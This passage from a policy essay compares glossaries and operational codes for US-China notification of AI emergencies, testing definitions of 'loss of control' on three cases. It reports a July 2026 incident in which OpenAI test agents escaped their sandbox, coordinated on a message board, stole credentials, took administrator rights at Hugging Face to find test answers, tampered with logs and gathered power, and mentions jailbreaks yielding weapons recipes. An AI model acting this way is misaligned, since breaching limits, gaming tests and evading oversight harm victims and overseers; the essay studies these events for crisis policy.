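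Aviation authorities eventually made the vocabulary more precise. Under international rules in force since 2012, pilots say "minimum fuel" when any further delay could leave them with less than their planned reserve, and "Mayday, Mayday, Mayday, fuel" when they expect to land with less than that reserve. Controllers treat the first call as a warning that an emergency may follow, and clear the way for the aircraft when they hear the second.

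### Definitions for thinking, codes for acting

A good glossary would not have saved the aircraft in the Avianca case, because everyone involved could have defined "priority" correctly. The crew needed a code, meaning a word that obliged the listener to act. People often describe both definitions and codes as "common language", although they serve different purposes.

A definition is useful to people who have time to compare ideas, so it can be long, include exceptions and record disagreements. Scholars have argued about "deterrence" for decades and have probably benefited from it. A code has to work for a duty officer who has never met the person they are contacting and has perhaps two minutes. It therefore needs few words, a clear rule for choosing among them, and a known response to each. People also have to practise using it, because they tend to fall back on habit under stress.

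A good code requires some earlier agreement on definitions. Pilots can use "minimum fuel" only because their rules specify the reserve, and regulators can rate a radiation leak only because a manual explains how to measure it. But most definitions never become codes. None of the three rivals' glossaries specifies whom an official should call or what the person answering should do, but they were not written for that purpose.

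The evidence is also stronger for the codes than for the glossaries. The evidence for the glossaries is mostly the participants' own opinions. Raymond Jeanloz, who worked on the 2008 glossary, told Physics Today that the process was "enormously useful", but no one appears to have tested whether officials who had read it misunderstood each other less. For the codes, there are message counts and accident investigations, although none of these compares similar crises with and without the code.

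### When vagueness helps

On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter about 110 kilometres from Hainan island. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, was lost. The damaged American aircraft landed on Hainan without permission, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days.

China demanded a formal apology, 道歉 (dàoqiàn). The United States refused because it thought the fighter had caused the collision in international airspace. On 11 April, Ambassador Joseph Prueher delivered a letter that said Americans were "very sorry" for the loss of the pilot, and also "very sorry" that the aircraft had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance. In English, "sorry" can express sympathy without accepting blame. Chinese official media used 深表歉意 (shēn biǎo qiànyì), roughly "to express deep apology or regret", which their readers could easily understand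 as an apology. The White House insisted that it had not apologised, and China released the crew.

An agreed definition of "sorry" would have made this settlement harder, because each government needed the word to mean something different to its own public. The letter gave them a text they could both accept, though other factors also helped. Both governments wanted to end the dispute, and China kept the aircraft for several more weeks.

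American and Chinese diplomats had used such differences before. In the 1979 communiqué that established diplomatic relations, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text uses 承认 (chéngrèn), which usually means "recognises". Washington relies on the English text. The two countries have tolerated the difference since, although they still argue about it.

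Ambiguity of this kind suits a political settlement, where each side can act on its own reading without endangering the other. Two publics can each feel satisfied with a different reading of "very sorry." In an operational message, the same ambiguity is dangerous. If the two sides understand "we have stopped the launch" differently, one may lower its guard while a missile is still on its way.

Neither precise nor vague words help if officials refuse to talk. During the EP-3 crisis, Richard Armitage, the American deputy secretary of state, complained that it was sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the telephone when very difficult issues arose. The problem recurred on 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately requested a secure call between Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin and the Chinese defence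 minister, Wei Fenghe, but China declined. Its defence ministry later said that shooting down the balloon had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

The two governments also described the object differently. Washington called it a surveillance balloon, while Beijing called it a civilian airship for weather research that had blown off course. Each understood what the other was saying but rejected the other's claim.

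American officials wanted a call because the situation was tense, and Chinese officials refused one for the same reason. Many American planners regard a hotline as a safety device to be used most when relations are worst. Chinese officials have often treated high-level military contact as something that depends on good relations, and have suspended it to show displeasure. This difference over what a call means also applies to the incident channel of September 2026. A glossary could record the difference, but only a prior commitment to answer would address it, and governments can break such commitments.

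## Trying the definitions on AI emergencies

Even if officials in Washington and Beijing answer the phone during an AI emergency, they still have to decide what to tell each other. Three cases show how much the experts' definitions would help. The first happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. The other two are hypothetical. In one, a group wants a biological weapon, and in the other, an AI agent is loose in a hospital network.

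### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. It had loosened their safeguards for the test but had not given them internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on these models got online anyway, shared what they found on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

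About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an inquiry by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Nearly 700 agents took part in the intrusion, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

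OpenAI took more than a week to notice the intrusion. Its agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before anyone there knew whose agents were responsible. A security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on 19 July. The company linked it to Hugging Face the next day and announced its own part on 21 July. According to a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, described in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

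OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first announcement that Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its own systems by the time the two companies spoke. OpenAI shut down the test runs, then deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it.

### Three cases and three tests

In the weapons case, a private group downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the files so that anyone can run it. The group asks the model for help making a biological weapon. Police arrest one member and find the conversations on a laptop.

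In the hospital case, an AI agent gets into the network of six hospitals in Guangdong, China, and doctors lose access to patient records. The agent is running on computers rented from an American cloud company, and nobody knows who started it or why. The case is plausible, since Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

The table applies the two expert teams' definitions of "loss of control" and the relevant Beijing red lines to each case.

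| Case | American definition | Chinese definition | Beijing red lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Arguably met until 19 July; not met after OpenAI stopped the agents | Met, because the agents did things that nobody intended | Power seeking: probably crossed. Cyberattacks: autonomous, but the harm may not count as "serious" |
| A group seeks a biological weapon | Not met, because the group directs the model | Met, because Li lists weapons knowledge under loss of control | Weapons: crossed only if the model "substantially" improves somebody's ability to design one |
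| An agent disrupts hospitals | Unknown until somebody finds out whether a person is directing the agent | Unknown for the same reason | Cyberattacks: the harm is probably serious enough, but nobody knows whether the agent acted autonomously |

**Hugging Face.** The American definition requires that humans be "unable to direct or oversee" the system. OpenAI's staff did not direct the agents to Hugging Face and did not know they were there. But the company began stopping the test runs on the day of the alert, so a lawyer could argue that its staff could have controlled the agents all along but were not watching. The Chinese definition requires only that the system did not do what people intended. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

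If the victim had been a Chinese company, an American official could have told Beijing on 21 July that OpenAI had the model locked away and that there was no loss of control. A Chinese official could have replied that loss of control had obviously occurred and asked why the Americans were denying it. Both would have been right by their own side's definition. They could have avoided the argument by giving dates, since both would have agreed that the agents were active until 19 July and then stopped.

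The disagreement could also have changed when Washington heard about the problem. In late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. Under the Chinese definition, this was a loss of control that an engineer could have reported that day, but an engineer following the American one might have reasoned that staff could still oversee the agent because they had just seen what it was doing.

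The Chinese definition could produce far too many reports, even though earlier reporting sounds better. OpenAI says AI agents often take unintended shortcuts in tests, most of them simple, such as looking up answers on a public website. Each would be a departure from what people intended. If companies had reported all of them, the serious case in May would have been easy to miss.

OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. Under the Beijing red lines, it is hard to call that a *due* increase in power. But an official who told Beijing that an American model had crossed a red line would be admitting a violation, even though neither government has adopted the lines as rules. Most officials would leave the red lines out, and the message would be no less useful.

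The two definitions lead to opposite answers in the biological weapon case, and a better translation would not reconcile them. An American who follows the Brookings definition sees criminals using a tool, while a Chinese counterpart who follows Li's paper for Tsinghua CISS sees a loss of control over weapons knowledge.

If China sent the first message and called the case "a loss of control incident involving biological weapons", an American duty officer might imagine an AI system trying to make a weapon by itself. The officer would probably first ask whether the Chinese had shut it down. The answer wouldn't help, because anybody with the files can run another copy. The officer should instead ask where the rest of the group is, what materials they have and whether they have released anything, and call the police and health authorities before any software engineers.

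The definitions could also affect when an incident begins. On Li's account, control over the knowledge fails when existing safeguards stop working, which might be the day a developer publishes a model that gives dangerous answers. An American official might see no incident until a group tries to use the knowledge, perhaps a year later. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reports that American security companies say users can trick Kimi, a series of models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, into giving recipes for biological weapons. If that is true, Beijing might need to notify Washington now under one glossary, but only after an arrest under the other.

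Applying the weapons red line would take even longer, because somebody would have to test carefully whether the model adds substantially to what the group could have found elsewhere. The police would not wait for the results, and the other government should not wait either.

Chinese usage is less uniform than the table implies. Xiao Qian of CISS discussed the coming government talks in *Foreign Policy* in August 2026. She used the categories of the *International AI Safety Report*, which separates misuse from malfunctions, and put biological weapons under misuse. A Chinese official who follows Xiao would understand an American message about this case, but one who follows Li might wonder why the Americans had not called it a loss of control. The American glossary has no entry for "misuse" that would explain the choice of term.

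**The hospitals.** The two definitions agree only because nobody can apply either yet. If the agent escaped from a laboratory, it is out of control under both. If a criminal is directing it, it is not out of control under either, because it is doing what a human wants. The agent might also belong to an intelligence agency, the possibility that would worry Beijing most.

Investigators may need days to find out which of these is true. Hugging Face could describe the July attack in some detail, but eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that the company still had not determined which language model was behind the agents. It had not ruled out either a hosted or an open-weight model. OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in to work out that the agents were its own.

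This would matter a great deal if the two governments made "loss of control" the condition for using their incident channel. American officials would first have to establish that nobody was directing the agent, while Chinese doctors could be working from paper records. The American entry on an "out of control AI-powered military crisis" fits the danger better because it covers doubt about another country's intentions. But it requires an AI-powered *military* asset, so it would not cover this agent unless such an asset turned out to be involved.

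### Two ways to report the hospital case

Suppose that on the evening of 3 March the American cloud company finds the agent on its computers and tells the US government. An official writes to Beijing and relies on the label:

> The United States informs China of a loss of control incident involving an AI agent, which is affecting hospitals in Guangdong. American authorities are responding urgently and will provide more information when they can.

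Another official uses the same information but leaves out the label:

> Affected: patient records at six hospitals in Guangdong. We know of no effect on medical equipment.<br>
> Since: 02:10 Beijing time on 3 March, possibly earlier.<br>
> Stopped: partly. At 19:40 Beijing time, an American cloud company shut down the computers the agent was using. The agent may be running elsewhere.<br>
> Ordered: no US government body ordered or authorised this. We do not know who started the agent.<br>
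> Asked: please tell us whether the hospitals have seen any activity since 19:40, and keep their network logs. We will write again at 23:00.

A Chinese duty officer learns from the first message that an AI agent is involved and that the Americans know about it. The officer may also conclude that nobody is directing the agent, because the American glossary defines "loss of control" that way. But the Americans don't know whether anyone is directing it. If a criminal turns out to be, the American official will have sent a false message in good faith, and Beijing may later take it for a cover story.

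A duty officer who follows the Chinese definition would learn less. It could mean that the agent has malfunctioned or that people are unable to stop it. Under either reading, the hospitals would not know whether the attack is still going on or what to do about it.

With the second message, hospital engineers can check their own records for 19:40. If the activity ended at that minute, they have some evidence that the Americans are describing the right computers and have shut them down. If it continued, both governments know within hours that the agent is running somewhere else. The statement about medical equipment also helps, because doctors can concentrate on the missing records, though they should still check the equipment themselves.

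The Chinese government can't check the denial, but it learns that the Americans claim to know their own agencies were not involved and don't claim to know who was. An honest sender can leave that question open and answer it at 23:00, while a liar might prefer to give a complete story that blames some criminal.

The factual message takes longer to write, because somebody has to ask the cloud company for times and ask several agencies whether they ordered anything. If one of them is slow to answer, the official should send the other four items first. The message also reveals that the government can get information from a cloud company within hours, which some officials might prefer to keep quiet.

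The two sides still need shared meanings. "Stopped" could mean that the agent has lost one set of computers or that it can no longer act anywhere, so the specimen describes what the cloud company did. "Ordered" is a bigger problem, because an agency might hire a contractor to collect Chinese medical data and leave the method to the contractor's agents. If those agents attacked the hospitals, nobody would have ordered the attack, but the agency would have authorised the work that led to it. The words "or authorised" cover most such cases, so a translator must keep them.

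Companies have already published notices of both kinds. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no evidence that they had tampered with public models, and it was still checking whether partners' or customers' data was affected. Readers had this information five days before OpenAI came forward, and they could use it without knowing who was responsible.

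A statement from the Chinese technology company Tencent was less helpful. In October 2026, researchers reported a "fleet" of agents linked to Tencent that were seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division answered that some agents had shown "unintended web-browsing behavior" and that it had found no evidence of "deliberate targeting or coordination". It said the activity came from evaluations of "third-party models". The passages that Khaleej Times quotes give the behavior a mild label but don't include dates, what the agents reached, whether they had stopped or whose models they were. A government that received only those passages would still need answers to nearly all of its questions.

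### Would settled terms prevent a misreading?

Xiao Qian has made the most serious argument for doing this work before an emergency. In the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, she warned that governments may increasingly see system failures as "hostile intent" because it is getting harder to tell a malfunction from unintended escalation or a deliberate attack. In *Foreign Policy*, she added that governments may have little time or information to make that distinction, and that an accident could therefore lead to retaliation.

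The July incident supports her. The agents were trying to pass a test, but they stole credentials, divided up the work and took administrator rights in several parts of Hugging Face's network, much as a foreign intelligence service might. Many kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct answers, because they wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had got them. OpenAI says none of this improved their scores. A Chinese analyst who found the same pattern on a Chinese network would have been very unlikely to guess the reason.

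A shared term might help an official explain quickly that an incident was not deliberate. If both governments understood "loss of control" to mean that a system had acted without orders and that its owner was trying to stop it, an official could say so immediately. The other government would at least have an explanation besides a deliberate attack to consider before anyone proposed retaliation.

But a government that suspects an attack will also suspect a message calling the event a loss of control, because an attacker would use the same words. Such a message therefore doesn't supply the assurance that Christopher LaRoche, quoted in *The Straits Times*, found missing from the hotline. Reporting when the activity stopped gives a little assurance, since the victim can check the time. In *Foreign Policy*, Xiao asks for ways to communicate about major incidents, starting with designated emergency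 contact points in both governments, and doesn't claim that definitions would be enough.

A more modest argument is that shared terms save time. Officials who have already agreed on their terms don't have to negotiate them through an interpreter during an emergency, and AI agents can do a lot in a few hours. In July, some agents went from running code on one group of Hugging Face machines to controlling several parts of its network in about a day. If two governments spent half of that day agreeing on what "contained" means, they would have less time to respond.

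One objection is that vocabulary caused almost none of the delay in July. OpenAI lost eight days because it did not see what its agents were doing. Once it had linked the agents to Hugging Face, it told the public within a day.

But a definition can also help people inside a company notice a problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on them. When the company dealt with a related security problem on 5 July, the leaders of the response did not know about the message board that colleagues had seen in May, and testing resumed. A rule that staff must report any agent that reaches the internet without permission might have put the two groups in contact. Such a rule needs a definition that an engineer can apply to a log file, and "unable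 to direct or oversee" is too vague for that.

### When the sender lies, guesses or fears a lawsuit

A sender may lie in any kind of message, and glossaries aren't meant to detect lies. Definitions help honest senders, who are presumably more common if both governments want the channel to work. They also make a lie easier to expose afterwards. If an official says that an agent is "contained", the other government can compare the claim with what happened, whereas without an agreed meaning the official could claim to have meant something weaker.

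Specific facts have the same advantage to a greater degree, because the receiver may be able to check a time or an address that night. A government that lies about one of them also risks having its next message disbelieved, when that message may be true.

Judging by the July attack, the sender's ignorance is a bigger problem than dishonesty. From 16 to 20 July, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew that OpenAI's agents were behind the attack. If Chinese officials had asked the US government on 17 July whether an American system was involved, a truthful official could only have said that nobody knew, and an overconfident one might have said no. Officials would also have had to check company records carefully, because Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs.

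Defenders of definitions can answer that people need to know very little about an incident to use some terms. "Unauthorised access by an AI agent" describes what happened to the victim and can be used before anybody knows the cause, but "loss of control" describes the relationship between the agent and its owner, which is about the last thing investigators will establish. The governments could also agree on words for uncertainty, such as "suspected" and "confirmed", and on what evidence each requires, which would be more useful than trying again to define loss of control.

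A duty officer on the line has no particular reason to know the unofficial definitions in Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, meaning that most knowledge of frontier AI is in companies, universities and specialist groups, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis. Staff also move on, and a successor would have to learn any private understanding from the beginning. President Trump recently replaced the White House's cyber director after a series of technology outages, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

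The best answer is that the channel will need only a few people, who can be taught the definitions. Each government could print a dozen short definitions on the notification form, in both languages. But the expert lists contradict each other, and the governments have not yet chosen between them or written their own. On 20 November Trump announced that he and President Xi would establish "joint guardrails" for AI, but he gave no details that could be used to train a duty officer.

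A label can also sound like an accusation or a confession. In a recent example that Xiao mentions, China's national vulnerability database described a flaw in Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as a "backdoor", and the Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. In ordinary security language, a backdoor is a hidden way in, and many readers will assume it was put there deliberately. A plain description of the flaw would have let engineers fix it without settling whether it was deliberate.

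An American company's lawyers might object to the phrase "loss of control" because a hospital could quote it as an admission in a claim for damages. Chinese officials might object for the opposite reason. In Li's analogy with armed groups, a government that says it had lost control could be trying to escape responsibility.

Companies that fear this may tell their governments nothing. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". American firms also have reputations and shareholders to protect.

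Leaving out the label would not remove this fear. The factual notice in the hospital case gives times, the location of the computers and the involvement of an American company, all of which would be more useful to a lawyer than a glossary term. The governments could reduce the problem by agreeing beforehand that a notification is not an admission of responsibility. A hospital could still sue the company, but an official could report what had happened without first asking a lawyer whether it counted as a loss of control.
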